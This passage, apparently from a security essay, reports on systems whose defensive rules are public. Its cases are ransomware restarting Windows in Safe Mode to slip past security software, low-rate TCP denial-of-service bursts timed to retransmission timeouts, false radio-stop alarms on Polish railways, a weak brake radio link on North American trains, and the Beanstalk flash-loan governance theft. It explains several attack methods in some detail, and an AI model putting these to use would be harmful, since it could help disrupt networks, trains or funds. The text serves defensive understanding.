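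In February 2026 Microsoft (2026) also announced that, from March, computers managed through one of its central services would stop keeping a readable copy of their exemptions in the Windows registry, the database of system settings. Administrators can still retrieve the list with Microsoft's tools, and computers outside that service are not affected. Companies that had been monitoring exemptions by reading the registry had to rewrite their checks.

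Neither change hides an exemption that a vendor publishes. The researcher Nathan McNulty pointed out in 2022 that Defender also adds some exemptions automatically when an administrator gives a server a particular role. An attacker who knows what a server does may be able to predict these without seeing its settings.

### Restarting in Safe Mode

Safe Mode starts Windows with only essential drivers and services so that people can repair a computer that isn't working properly. Faulty third-party software often causes the problem, so Windows leaves most of it out, including many security products. While the computer is in Safe Mode, this is like exempting the whole machine from scanning by those products. Keeping this secret would be pointless, because anyone with a Windows computer can start it in Safe Mode and see what runs.

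Brandt's *Snatch ransomware reboots PCs into Safe Mode to bypass protection* describes attacks that the security company Sophos investigated in 2019. The ransomware restarted the victim's computer in Safe Mode before encrypting its files. Sophos suspected it did this to avoid security software that "often won't run in Safe Mode". The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, later highlighted this behaviour in a joint advisory, covered in Dark Reading's *FBI, CISA Issue Joint Warning on 'Snatch' Ransomware-as-a-Service*.

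Other groups adopted the method. *AvosLocker ransomware reboots in Safe Mode and installs tools for remote access* (Paganini, 2021) names REvil and BlackMatter as earlier users. MITRE's *Safe Mode Boot* (2026) lists seven ransomware families but omits Snatch and BlackMatter, so the true number is higher.

Huntress's *Akira Hits Safe Mode* describes an Akira ransomware attack on 4 August 2026 that went wrong for the attacker. The attacker entered the victim's network through a remote-access system that required only a password, copied files to cloud storage, and then restarted a server in Safe Mode with networking. The restart stopped both Huntress's monitoring software and Defender's real-time protection. The attacker's remote-control tool kept working because they had already added it to the services that Safe Mode starts.

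Safe Mode left the server with less usable memory, and the ransomware ran out of memory soon after launching. Defender recognised the ransomware in a scheduled scan more than an hour later but could not remove it until the attacker had restarted the server normally. Huntress warned that the ransomware might have worked on a machine with more memory, and that the attacker could still threaten to publish the stolen files.

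### Which remedies survive an informed attacker

The remedies differ most in what they leave open to an attacker who knows the exemptions, the settings and the behaviour of Safe Mode.

| Remedy | What changes | What a fully informed attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the exemption | The scanner checks the folder or program again | Use malware that the scanner doesn't recognise |
| Hide the exemption | Ordinary users can't read the list | Use the exempt folder exactly as before |
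| Limit who can start Safe Mode | Fewer accounts have the necessary rights | Take over one of those accounts |
| Run security software in Safe Mode | The restart no longer switches it off | Look for a machine without the software |

Removing an exemption works well only when the server can tolerate the scanning. Microsoft could withdraw four entries from its exemption list because Exchange no longer needed them. Withdrawing the exemptions for live databases would bring back the failures that the list was meant to prevent.

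A necessary exemption is less dangerous if few users can write to the exempt folder, because an attacker who reads about the exemption still needs elevated privileges to use it. MITRE advises software developers to install their programs in system folders that already restrict access, and administrators to exempt only what they must.

Defenders can also add checks that don't depend on where a file is. Since June 2021, Exchange has supported an interface that lets antivirus software inspect what the server is handling, and Microsoft recommends it for detecting attacks on Exchange. In 2020, Microsoft researchers described detecting web shells by their behaviour, for example when an email service suddenly launches a command tool. Attackers can learn these rules too, and in the 2022 campaign they avoided the usual command tools to escape that kind of detection.

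Hiding the list of exempt folders takes little effort and can slow down an attacker, though not one who already knows what is on it. Without the list, an intruder who lacks administrator rights has to guess which folders are exempt, and a wrong guess may set off an alert.

To counter attacks that use Safe Mode, MITRE recommends limiting administrator accounts and making sure that security software runs in that mode. Limiting accounts makes the attack harder to prepare but does not help once the attacker has an administrator account. Running security software in Safe Mode stops the restart from disabling it but makes some repairs harder. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, and administrators fixed many of them by starting Safe Mode and deleting the bad file. That repair might have been impossible if the faulty software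 had also loaded in Safe Mode.

Security software can also block attempts to disable it while it is still running. My TechDecisions reported that when attackers using AvosLocker ran a script to disable security products before restarting, Sophos's tamper protection stopped the script from disabling Sophos's services. Huntress recommends an alert whenever someone changes the startup settings or a computer starts in Safe Mode. An alert about changed settings can go out before the protection stops, but it leaves little time to respond. The Akira attacker's remote-control session lasted less than ten minutes, including the restart.

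Protecting Safe Mode also does nothing for computers that have no security software. In the August case, Huntress's software was on only a fraction of the machines the attacker had listed. In an earlier attack, an Akira user created a new virtual machine on the victim's equipment and ran the ransomware there, out of reach of Huntress's software.

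## The internet's retransmission timer

Computers send each other web pages, emails and files using the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), a set of rules that has long included a published recovery delay. When a connection loses too much data at once, the sender stops, waits and then resumes. Kuzmanovic and Knightly (2003) showed in *Low-Rate TCP-Targeted Denial of Service Attacks* that an attacker who knows how long the sender waits can keep connections stalled with little traffic.

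### How a sender recovers

A TCP sender splits data into packets, and the receiver acknowledges the ones that arrive. The time between sending a packet and getting its acknowledgement is the round-trip time, typically tens to hundreds of milliseconds. The sender keeps several packets in flight and adjusts how many based on how busy the network seems. If a single packet goes missing, acknowledgements for the later ones reveal the gap. The sender then quickly resends the missing packet and slows down.

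An overloaded router may discard so many packets that too few acknowledgements come back to reveal the loss. The sender then relies on a timer. When the timer runs out, the sender cuts the number of packets in flight to one, resends that packet and doubles the timer. If the first wait is one second, the sender tries again 1, 3 and 7 seconds after the original transmission. Once a retry succeeds, the sender speeds up again and the timer soon returns to its usual value.

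That usual value depends on the connection. Leaving out a small correction for the precision of the computer's clock, the rule is

timeout = the larger of m and (average round-trip time + 4 × its typical variation)

where m is a minimum wait. A connection with an average round trip of 100 milliseconds and a variation of 20 would get a timeout of 180 milliseconds without the minimum. But Paxson and Allman (2000), in *Computing TCP's Retransmission Timer*, the standard in force in 2003, recommended rounding any value below one second up to one second. Connections with very different round trips therefore all waited the same time.

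The minimum wait is a compromise between resending packets that were only late, which adds copies to a network that is already full, and sitting idle after the congestion has cleared. Allman and Paxson's 1999 measurements suggested that TCP came close to its best performance if every connection, however fast, waited at least one second before resending.

### Bursts timed to the wait

The attacker sends a short, fast burst of packets through a router that the victims share. The burst fills the router's queue, and the router discards the victims' packets. The victims time out together, wait one second and resume at nearly the same moment, when the attacker sends another burst. The attacker sends nothing between bursts, so the average traffic stays low.

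The attacker doesn't need to track individual connections, because the shared minimum timeout synchronises them. Autonomous weapons, or any other machines that all restart after the same fixed delay, could give an attacker a similar opening.

Doubling the wait does not help the victims. If the bursts come once a second, the retries at 1, 3 and 7 seconds each hit a burst. If they come slightly less often, the first retry gets through, the sender resets its timer to one second, and the next burst stops the sender again.

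Kuzmanovic and Knightly modelled how much of the link's capacity the victims can still use. If the time between bursts is T, and T is no shorter than the minimum wait m, the victims are silent for m seconds of each period and send for the rest:

throughput = (T − m)/T = 1 − m/T

The table shows this for a one-second minimum. The figures in its last column are for bursts that each last a tenth of a second and use the link's full speed.

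| Time between bursts | Share of the link the victims can use | Attacker's average traffic, as a share of the link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0 | 10% |
| 1.5 seconds | One third | 6.7% |
| 2 seconds | One half | 5% |

Sending more attack traffic can do less harm. If the bursts come every 0.75 seconds, every other burst arrives while the victims are still waiting. The victims resume after one second and can send until the next burst at 1.5 seconds, so they keep a third of the link. Bursts every half second would stop them completely, but would use twice as much traffic as bursts every second.

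### What the model assumes, and what happened on real networks

The formula applies only if each burst disrupts the router for at least the round-trip time of every connection, so that senders lose all the data they have in flight. Every sender's calculated timeout must also be below the minimum, so that all senders wait the same time. If only some connections meet both conditions, the formula holds for those, and the others are largely unaffected.

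Kuzmanovic and Knightly simulated 20 connections with round trips of 20 to 460 milliseconds. Bursts lasting 100 milliseconds throttled the connections with round trips of up to about 180 milliseconds and did less harm to the slower ones. With 80 connections, the slower ones took up the spare capacity and the link was more than 90 per cent full, so an operator who looked only at total traffic might have seen nothing wrong.

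Measured throughput differs from the formula's prediction even when both conditions hold. The formula assumes that victims fill the link as soon as their wait ends, but a real sender starts with one packet and builds up, so it often gets less throughput than predicted. Other connections get more than predicted because their round trip is longer than the burst and some of their packets get through.

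The researchers also attacked their own file transfers on real networks, with the sender set to the standard one-second minimum timeout. In the wide-area test, both ends of the transfer were at ETH Zurich and the attack came from EPFL in Lausanne, eight network hops from the receiver. Bursts of 100 milliseconds at 10 Mb/s, sent every 1.1 seconds, averaged 909 kb/s and cut the transfer from 9.8 to 1.2 Mb/s. That is about 12 per cent of its normal speed, compared with the 9 per cent the formula predicts. The same bursts sent from inside ETH cut it to 8 per cent.

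Routers can look for connections that send too much. Kuzmanovic and Knightly simulated one such scheme, but it had no noticeable effect on the attack when the bursts were timed to do the most damage, because it measured traffic over periods much longer than a burst. Measuring over shorter periods would flag many legitimate connections, which also send in bursts. The attacker therefore stays under the router's limit as well as timing the bursts to the victims' recovery.

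### Attacks on routing sessions

In *Low-Rate TCP-Targeted DoS Attack Disrupts Internet Routing*, Zhang, Mao and Wang tried the attack on Border Gateway Protocol sessions, the TCP connections through which networks exchange information about which destinations they can reach. A router that receives nothing from its neighbour for a set time closes the session and drops every route it learned from that neighbour. This fail-safe makes sense because a silent neighbour may have failed, but it can make destinations unreachable and disrupt other networks.

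TCP's doubling rule makes the fail-safe easier to set off. As the waits grow, the router tries to send less often, so an attacker can silence it long enough by blocking only a few packets in a row. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the minimum was six packets on one model and eight on another.

On a laboratory link, attack traffic averaging 42 per cent of capacity closed the session in as many as 30 per cent of trials. The fastest success took 216 seconds. When the session stayed open, attack traffic averaging 27 per cent of capacity increased the time needed to send a full routing table from 85 seconds to as much as an hour. Both shares are much larger than the 9 per cent in the Swiss test. Zhang and colleagues note that the major links between networks have enough spare capacity to be difficult targets.

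The routers in the study did not all follow the one-second recommendation, and their software was proprietary, so the researchers inferred the minimum waits with a testing program. They then tried an attack that did not use this knowledge. Eight machines in different places sent bursts at random intervals towards a session that the team had set up on its own small link. All 50 attempts closed the session, after 19 minutes on average. The machines' combined traffic averaged more than a third of the link's capacity, so not knowing the timer probably made the attack less efficient.

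Zhang and colleagues considered defending against the attack by hiding the timer and the layout of the network, but this would also hide the layout from people with legitimate reasons to study it. They preferred to have routers give routing packets priority over other traffic, which the routers they studied could already do but did not do by default. With priority switched on, the attack no longer slowed the transfer of routing tables, provided that the attacker's packets were not also marked as high priority. Routers at the edge of a network therefore have to remove such markings from incoming traffic. This defence works well even if the attacker knows exactly how it works, because the attacker's bursts of traffic no longer displace the routing packets.

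### Randomising the wait

Priority works for a small, important class of traffic, but it can't protect all connections from each other. For TCP in general, researchers proposed that senders wait a random time before retransmitting, much as some airports randomise their patrols.

Kuzmanovic and Knightly analysed a version in which each sender picks its minimum wait at random between a and b seconds. An attacker who knows the range but not the individual choices does best by sending a burst every b seconds, when even the slowest sender has just resumed. With n long-running connections, the throughput that remains is roughly

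n/(n + 1) × (b − a)/b

If the range is 1 to 1.5 seconds, a single connection keeps a sixth of the link. Many connections together keep about a third, because some resume early and use the link until the next burst. That is better than the zero predicted for a fixed wait, but the attacker still takes away at least two thirds of the link, and needs a third less traffic than before because the bursts come less often.

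A wider range would help more, but lowering a brings back the premature retries that the minimum was meant to prevent. Raising b makes senders wait longer after ordinary congestion, which slows short web downloads. Kuzmanovic and Knightly concluded that randomisation can reduce the damage but not prevent the attack.

Yang, Gerla and Sanadidi (2004), in *Defense against low-rate TCP-targeted denial-of-service attacks*, were more favourable to randomised timeouts. They argued that an attacker who can't predict the next timeout can't send a burst at exactly the right moment. In their simulations, randomised timeouts effectively reduced the attack's impact and remained fair to other connections. The two papers agree that randomising helps and differ mainly on how much. The argument about prediction is weaker against an attacker who needs to know only the longest possible timeout.

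A fix to TCP itself also has to reach a huge number of computers. Sun, Lui and Yau thought this might not be practical, and in *Defending Against Low-rate TCP Attacks* they proposed that routers look for the attack's regular rhythm and then limit the bursts. Zhang and colleagues judged that nobody had shown a detector to be accurate and scalable enough for real networks. Years later, *A Survey of Distributed Denial of Service Attacks and Defenses* (2020) found that existing defences still did not handle low-rate attacks effectively.

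### Current standards and operating systems

*Computing TCP's Retransmission Timer* (Paxson, Allman and colleagues, 2011), the current standard, still recommends a minimum timeout of one second, though it notes that later research might support a shorter one. Its security section covers attackers who delay packets or forge acknowledgements. It does not mention timed bursts, which had been publicly known for eight years.

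Newer general guidance is looser. In *Requirements for Time-Based Loss Detection*, Allman (2020) asks for an initial wait of at least one second when the sender knows nothing about the connection, but sets no minimum after that. Allman wrote that a number of systems already used minimums below one second without any known large-scale safety problems. Senders must still lengthen the wait after each failure.

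Linux has a default minimum of 200 milliseconds for the retransmission timer. Solaris has the same default, according to Oracle's *_rexmit_interval_min Parameter*, and Microsoft (2018) showed 300 milliseconds in the Windows settings for internet connections. Administrators can change these values, and a change to Linux proposed by Xing (2025) in *tcp* would let a program set the minimum separately for each connection.

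A shorter minimum wait weakens the attack, although Allman's guidance does not present it as a defence. With a minimum of 0.2 seconds, the formula predicts that a burst every second would leave the victims 80 per cent of the link. To stop the victims' traffic completely, the attacker would need a burst every 0.2 seconds. If each burst lasted 0.1 seconds at full speed, the attack would average half the link's capacity and be much easier to notice. In their work on routers, Zhang and colleagues similarly argued that a low-rate attack becomes impossible when the minimum wait is short compared with the shortest burst that works. The protection is weaker where round trips are very short, because shorter bursts may then be enough.

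Lowering the minimum timeout to 200 milliseconds also makes the victims harder to synchronise. A connection with a calculated timeout of 180 milliseconds is still raised to 200, but one with a calculated timeout of 350 milliseconds keeps that value. The one-second minimum would have raised both to one second.

### Why the timer could not be secret

Severe congestion clears only if senders in general hold back. Their software comes from many makers, who all need to know the rule. A sender that resumes too early adds packets to a network the others are trying to relieve. Paxson and colleagues write that the internet relies "to a considerable degree" on correct use of the timer to avoid congestion collapse, in which the network is so overloaded that little useful data gets through.

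Even without a published standard, an attacker could learn the timer's length by connecting two computers, discarding the acknowledgements and timing how long the sender waited before retransmitting. Randomising the wait hides each sender's choice, but the makers would still have to agree on a range. The timer protects the network only because all senders follow the same rule, and anyone with a computer on the internet has a copy of that rule.

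## Emergency stop signals on railways

Polish trains brake automatically when their radios pick up an emergency alarm, whoever sent it. This public rule, called radio-stop, prevents accidents only because all the trains follow it, but it also lets outsiders stop trains. A radio link that controls the rear brakes of many North American trains has a similar weakness, which the rail industry knew about for years before the US government published a notice about it.

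### How radio-stop works

A railway worker who sees a danger, such as a car stuck on a level crossing, can send the alarm by radio. Every equipped train in range, which may be several kilometres, then makes an emergency stop. Piotr Combik, who chairs the transport group of an association of Polish security chiefs, explains in Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* that the alarm only stops trains and can't change a signal or send a train down a different line.

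The emergency stop signal is unencrypted and requires no proof of the sender's identity, according to an analysis by the security news site Niebezpiecznik reported in Notes from Poland (2023). This is a sensible choice if accidents are the only concern, because obeying a mistaken alarm usually delays trains by a few minutes, while ignoring a genuine one may kill people. The nearest worker and the approaching train may belong to different companies, and any check on the sender could fail and leave the train running.

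Yaniv Mallet of Cylus, a railway security company, told Industrial Cyber that the designers of many older rail systems built in fail-safes and did not see a stopped train as a concern. They did not plan for someone stopping many trains on purpose. Mallet said the technical specification, including the emergency stop, was publicly available online for interoperability. Trains from many operators share the Polish network, and their radios must all recognise the same alarm.

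Keeping the specification secret would probably have helped only a little. Every operator and radio supplier would still have needed a copy, and anyone listening to a real alarm could have learned what it sounded like. But the public instructions meant that pranksters did not have to work out the signal themselves, which people acting on a whim might not have bothered to do.

### The stops of August 2023

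At about 23:30 on 25 August 2023, false alarms stopped more than 20 trains near Szczecin, in north-western Poland. Traffic resumed around 02:00, according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. Between alarms, the sender played the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin.

On Sunday 27 August, three more false alarms stopped several trains in Podlaskie, in the north-east. Police arrested two men, aged 24 and 29, at a flat in Białystok at about 1 p.m. the same day. One was a serving police officer. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reported that the weekend's false alarms stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions.

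On Monday 28 August, Niebezpiecznik predicted more such incidents because anyone could stop trains this way. By 13:00 the next day, false alarms had stopped 25 trains in four regions, Reuters reported.

Polish commentators disagreed about the motive. Niebezpiecznik called the incidents pranks and said it was surprising that nobody had thought of them sooner, given the tension on Poland's borders. A deputy interior minister saw them as an attempt to destabilise the country before the October election. Andrzej Bartosiewicz, who heads the association of security chiefs, told Industrial Cyber that the number of incidents did not exceed the usual several hundred a year, which had long counted as hooliganism. These were unusual because so many occurred within a few days and some included Russian propaganda.

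The trains braked in the same way whatever the sender's motive. A foreign intelligence service could exploit the system as easily as the people responsible for several hundred pranks a year, and those pranks make a hostile campaign harder to recognise.

### Whether a false stop is harmless

Ireneusz Merchel, then head of PKP PLK, the state company that manages the Polish rail network, said false alarms never affected safety. In a statement that Radio Kraków reported in August 2023, Merchel said the alarms delayed passenger trains by tens of seconds to somewhat over ten minutes. Merchel added that the system had prevented many dangerous events and that the railway needed it.

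Most delays are short because of the recovery rule. After an alarm, the dispatcher and the driver contact each other at once to check whether it came from their area. If it did not, the trains move on within a few minutes, Merchel told Radio Kraków. However, an attacker can send another alarm once the trains are moving again. The disruption near Szczecin lasted about two and a half hours, far longer than the delays Merchel described.

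Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW, 2025) announced that police had arrested a 57-year-old man in Wrocław on 3 April 2025. The agency said he had been stopping trains on the city's bridges since March 2024, which risked a large-scale transport catastrophe. A court ordered him held for three months.

The search took several months. ABW's *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku* lists military counterintelligence, the cybercrime police, the railway guards and the telecoms regulator among the services involved. Officers caught the man while he was trying to stop another train. A false alarm is brief and its sender can leave immediately, so the threat of arrest is a weak defence even when several agencies are looking.

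The two official views conflict less than they appear to, because they describe different cases. Merchel was describing a typical false alarm, several months before the Wrocław stops began. The alarm does not affect the signals that keep other trains out of the section of track a stopped train occupies, so a collision is unlikely. ABW was describing someone who repeatedly stopped trains on bridges. It did not explain what kind of catastrophe it feared, but a train on a bridge is harder for passengers to leave and for rescuers to reach. The sender of a false alarm can choose where the train stops, just as an attacker can choose where a drone hovers by disrupting its link.

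Prosecutors had also treated the 2023 stops as dangerous, charging the two men arrested in Białystok with causing an imminent danger to land traffic, among other things. The men faced up to eight years in prison. PKP PLK told the public at the time that passengers had been in no danger.

Hard braking can also damage trains. During a drivers' protest in September 2026, excessive braking to 20 km/h shifted the tyres (the steel rims around the wheels) on two PKP Intercity trains, and both arrived late, according to Rynek Kolejowy's *Znowu przesunięte obręcze w pociągach PKP Intercity. Przez strajk maszynistów* (2026). The protest was unrelated to radio-stop, and a single emergency stop may not cause such damage.

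Frequent false alarms may also make dispatchers less careful with genuine ones, as with intrusion alarms on a computer network. That could happen even if every false stop were harmless in itself.

### Adding authentication to a working railway

The obvious remedy is an alarm that outsiders can't imitate. Poland's infrastructure ministry told parliament in January 2025 that PKP PLK planned to start studying one that year with its radio suppliers (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). If the tests succeeded and the train operators accepted the result, the company could introduce the alarm on its lines. In 2024 it had also begun replacing 500 old radio sets with models that could send a modified alarm. The ministry reported in February 2025 that the company had bought all 500 new sets and was installing them at traffic control posts (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025).

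For new radios at the control posts to protect trains, the trains must also detect the new alarm and, eventually, stop responding to the old one. The table shows why this change is awkward.

| Alarm that the train obeys | A worker sends a genuine alarm from an old radio | An outsider imitates the old alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Old only | The train stops | The train stops |
| Old and new | The train stops | The train stops |
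| New only | The train keeps going | The train keeps going |

During the changeover, trains have to obey both the old alarm and the new one, so the railway pays for new equipment but is as exposed to attack as before. It is protected only once trains stop obeying the old alarm, which they can't safely do until everyone who might need to send an alarm has a new radio. One late operator can therefore delay the protection for all the others.

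In 2023 Merchel said replacing the old analogue sets with digital ones would cost about 200 million zloty (roughly €45 million), and that train operators would bear most of it. PKP PLK had intended to replace the sets gradually, alongside a new digital radio network, but decided to speed up after the August stops. At one point the operators still had 42 per cent of their devices to replace, according to Radio Kraków. If those devices could not detect a new alarm, switching to it then would have left a large share of trains unable to receive it.

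Making the alarm "harder to imitate" would also protect it less than authentication would. If the new alarm were the same every time, someone could record it and play it back. A stronger design would use secret keys to make each alarm different, and the railway could then safely publish the rest of the specification, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle. But thousands of radios would need keys, and the railway would have to cancel the key of any radio that went missing. The designers would also have to decide what a train does when it receives an alarm that it can't verify. If it stops, outsiders can still halt trains with fake alarms, but if it carries on, it could crash when a fault in the keys makes a real alarm unverifiable.

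The ministry said in January 2025 that the railway could not fully switch off the analogue system until it had a working GSM-R network, which is a railway version of an older mobile phone standard. PKP PLK had equipped about 1,600 km of line, and a further project was to cover about 13,800 km. The ministry could not give a completion date because PKP PLK and its contractor were in mediation. PKP PLK (2024) had blamed the delay on the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and a lack of effort by the contractor, a consortium that included a Nokia company.

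The first sections of the GSM-R network, near Warsaw and Gdańsk, went live in December 2025, and eleven more were due to be in full operation from 8 March 2026, according to PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026). Together they cover about 1,500 km, including main lines through Wrocław. PKP PLK said that GSM-R greatly reduces the risk of unauthorised alarms, which it called one of the main flaws of the old radio system.

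Railway PRO's *Poland completes installation of GSM-R on the Central Railway Line* reported that tests on the line, which runs south from Warsaw, would start in August 2026. It valued the whole project at more than 3 billion zloty (€710 million), though the new network also carries voice calls and train-control data. In May 2026, Ministerstwo Infrastruktury (2026) expected the main part to be ready by the end of 2029, more than six years after the Szczecin stops. Until then, trains running beyond the digital lines will still need the old alarm.

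Combik warned in 2023 that GSM-R, a digital radio system for railways, has known weaknesses, that losing the connection also triggers emergency braking, and that one control point serves many more trains than a false radio-stop alarm can reach. Damage to fibre-optic cables in Germany had already shown in 2022 how far such a disruption could spread. On 23 June 2026, a failure of the digital radio system halted trains across Germany for about two hours, as Rzeczpospolita's *Tajemnicza awaria w Niemczech. Przestały jeździć pociągi* (2026) reported. Authentication can't prevent this kind of stop, because a train that loses its radio connection receives no command to check.

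### The brake link on North American trains

North American freight trains used to end with a caboose, a wagon for the crew. In the 1980s railways began replacing it with a small device that reports to the locomotive by radio and can apply the brakes at the rear when the locomotive signals it to. The security writer Bruce Schneier remarks in *Hacking Trains* (2025) that the system seems to predate "any care about security".

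On 10 July 2025 the US government published a notice of the weakness and catalogued it as CVE-2025-1727. According to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), the link's authentication is too weak to prevent attackers from sending their own brake commands. These could stop a train suddenly or, more seriously, "induce brake failure". CISA knew of no attacks that had used the flaw.

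The industry had known for much longer. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* gives the history, largely as told by Neil Smith, a researcher who found the flaw in 2012 and reported it to a predecessor of CISA. He and the agency spent several years trying to persuade the Association of American Railroads (AAR), which maintains the standard, to fix it. Smith said the AAR wanted proof from a real railway instead of a laboratory. This was hard to provide because a test could have caused the harm it was meant to demonstrate.

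The dispute became public in 2016, when the Boston Review published an article based on Smith's findings and the AAR replied that it was inaccurate. In 2018 another researcher, Eric Reuter, found the same flaw and presented technical details at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. Smith later learned that someone had reported the flaw to the AAR in 2005. Smith resubmitted the findings in 2024, and the AAR eventually announced that it would act.

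### What the years without a notice protected

After 2018, the lack of a notice could have hidden very little from attackers, because anyone interested could study the details Reuter had presented. Before 2016, silence may have kept the idea from people who would not have thought of it themselves. But at least three people or groups found the flaw independently, and a capable attacker could have done the same.

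No attacks are known, but that does not show whether keeping the flaw quiet helped. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told SecurityWeek that an attacker would need physical access to rail lines, specialised equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol, which makes widespread attacks less feasible. Smith said that an attack was cheap, could be launched from far away and could derail trains or shut down the national railway. Publishing the flaw early would have carried little risk if Butera is right. If Smith is right, publishing before a fix existed would have been risky, but running trains for another 13 years with the flaw in place was also dangerous.

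The lack of an official notice protected the railways from pressure to replace the link. Railways buying new devices had less reason to ask whether the devices had the flaw, and the AAR could treat the matter as a dispute with one researcher. But a notice would not have given operators a quick remedy. Most of CISA's advice concerns firewalls and internet connections, which don't protect a radio link. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, says it has no software fix planned for existing devices and that the long-term solution is new equipment and a new protocol.

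SecurityWeek reported that railways would need to upgrade about 25,000 devices in locomotives and 45,000 at the ends of trains, starting in 2026. Particle News' *CISA issues CVE for freight train braking flaw* gives 2027 as the target for introducing the replacement protocol. The changeover is difficult for the same reason as Poland's, because a locomotive and the device at the end of its train must use the same protocol, and railways have to keep running trains while they replace both. If railways had started in 2012, they might have replaced many devices as they wore out, as PKP PLK once planned to do with its radios.

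However, publicity alone might not have brought a quick repair. In Poland, the alarm's specification was public and false alarms stopped trains hundreds of times a year, but PKP PLK kept to gradual replacement of the radios its emergency alarms depended on until the stops of August 2023 made the problem a national issue. Even then, it could not replace the radios quickly.

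## Financial programs whose every rule is public

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many independent computers keep synchronised. The program can hold money and pay it out under conditions written into its code, without a bank or broker approving each payment. People use smart contracts to lend, trade and issue currencies, which is called decentralised finance, or DeFi.

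Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, come closest to testing what happens when all of a system's rules are public. Every computer that maintains the blockchain has to run the program and get the same result, so each needs a copy. Depositors also want to know what a program can do with their money, so developers usually publish readable code and a white paper explaining the design. A thief can study all of this and, unlike someone attacking a train, can rehearse the theft on a private copy of the blockchain as often as they like.

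### The Beanstalk theft

Beanstalk issued a digital coin, the Bean, meant to be worth one dollar. Anyone who deposited Beans or certain other assets in its reserves received votes on changes to the program. Normally a change took effect only after voting had closed. In an emergency, a proposal at least 24 hours old could take effect immediately with two-thirds of the votes. A version of Beanstalk's white paper written after the theft explains that the project had to balance giving people time to consider a proposal against being able to upgrade quickly in an emergency.

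*Governance Hacking* (2022), an essay by the blogger InfiniteSn4ke, points out that the emergency rule was also in the original white paper. On 16 April 2022 someone deposited enough Beans to be allowed to submit proposals, then submitted two. One would donate $250,000 to Ukraine. The other would send Beanstalk's reserves to the attacker. Nobody could tell this by reading the second proposal because, according to Stephens in *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, it would make Beanstalk run code at an address that was still empty. Stephens also says the donation drew attention away from this proposal.

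A day later the attacker took out flash loans worth more than $1 billion. A flash loan needs no collateral, because the borrower has to repay it within the same transaction. If the repayment fails, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, including the loan. The attacker converted the money into assets that Beanstalk accepted and gained about 79 per cent of the votes by depositing them. They then used the emergency procedure to pass the proposal, collected the reserves and repaid the loans, all in one transaction.

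The thief took about $77 million in assets other than Beanstalk's own, according to *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement from the development team, Beanstalk Farms. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* gives a similar profit of $76 million. Both figures are less than half the $182 million loss reported in headlines. The rest of the haul was in Beans, which the team destroyed, as gmhacker.eth explains in *Hack Analysis*. People who held Beans also lost money. On the day of the attack, CoinDesk (2022) reported that the coin had fallen 86 per cent below its one-dollar target.

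### The assumption that failed

Beanstalk's emergency rule depended on anyone with two-thirds of the votes having a lasting stake in the project and not wanting to ruin it. But the program calculated votes from the deposits it held at that moment, so money borrowed for seconds counted as much as savings deposited months earlier.

A higher threshold would not have fixed this. If everyone else holds H votes, an attacker who needs a share s of the total must borrow

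x = H × s/(1 − s)

votes. Two-thirds requires twice as many votes as everyone else has, and 90 per cent requires nine times as many. With 79 per cent, the attacker already had almost four times as many. A 90 per cent threshold would therefore have required a loan about two and a half times as large, which is a matter of how much lenders have available.

The 24-hour wait didn't help either, because it applied to the proposal, not to the votes. The attacker could wait a day and then borrow the money. The ordinary procedure was safe from flash loans because there was a gap between the close of voting and the proposal taking effect, and no flash loan can last through that gap. The emergency procedure removed the gap to save time.

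Stephens notes that flash loans made the attack cheap but were not essential, because any large enough holder could have done the same. Without flash loans, though, that holder would have had to risk their own money.

### Warnings in public

Because the rules were public, honest users could also look for flaws, and at least one found this one. The Verge's *Beanstalk founders dismissed concerns about governance attacks before losing $182 million* describes a discussion on the project's chat server on 12 February 2022, two months before the theft. A user called Mr Mochi wrote that the rules did not seem to account for flash-loan attacks on voting, and asked whether there would be an emergency body that could block them. An account belonging to Publius, the founders' collective name, replied that such manipulation was no concern until people could trade the votes. The reply overlooked that an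 attacker could get votes by making a deposit.

Five days before the theft, another user asked during a live Q&A why the program was safe from flash loans. A member of Publius addressed only price manipulation.

An audit did not prevent the attack. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the security firm Omniscia had audited Beanstalk's code, but said after the attack that the code in use was different from the code it had audited. The developers disputed Omniscia's account. An audit covers one version of a program, and users who see a published audit may not check whether the program has changed since.

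### What Beanstalk changed

Beanstalk kept the two-thirds threshold and the 24-hour wait when it rebuilt its voting system. The new rules, set out in Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Community Multisig* (2022), count votes by what each person held when the proposal was made, so borrowing a billion dollars the next day adds no votes.

The rebuilt system also has nine people who hold signing keys, and five of them must approve a change that passes a vote before it takes effect. The signers are supposed to check that the code does what the proposal claims and to follow the vote unless an attack has distorted it. They can also pause the program in an emergency.

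Human signers create a new target, since whoever controls five keys controls the program. Beanstalk Farms tried to protect the signers by keeping them anonymous, even from one another, but anonymity would also make it easier for them to steal the money and disappear. Publius therefore planned to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list of names and leave the list with a lawyer, who could release it if necessary. The signers' anonymity is one of the few parts of the design that depend on secrecy, and the rules for what they may do are public.

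### A bad position for a shared fund

Hyperliquid is an exchange where people bet on the prices of digital coins, often with more money than they have deposited. A trader can take a short position, which gains when a coin's price falls and loses when it rises. Traders deposit collateral to cover losses. If the collateral runs low, the exchange liquidates the position by closing it or passing it to someone else. As a backstop, a shared fund of users' money called HLP takes over failing positions.

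The backstop lets the exchange deal with a failing position when nobody else wants it. It also limits the trader's loss on that position to the collateral, and the fund bears any further loss. In March 2025 a trader took advantage of this limit by deliberately triggering the backstop.

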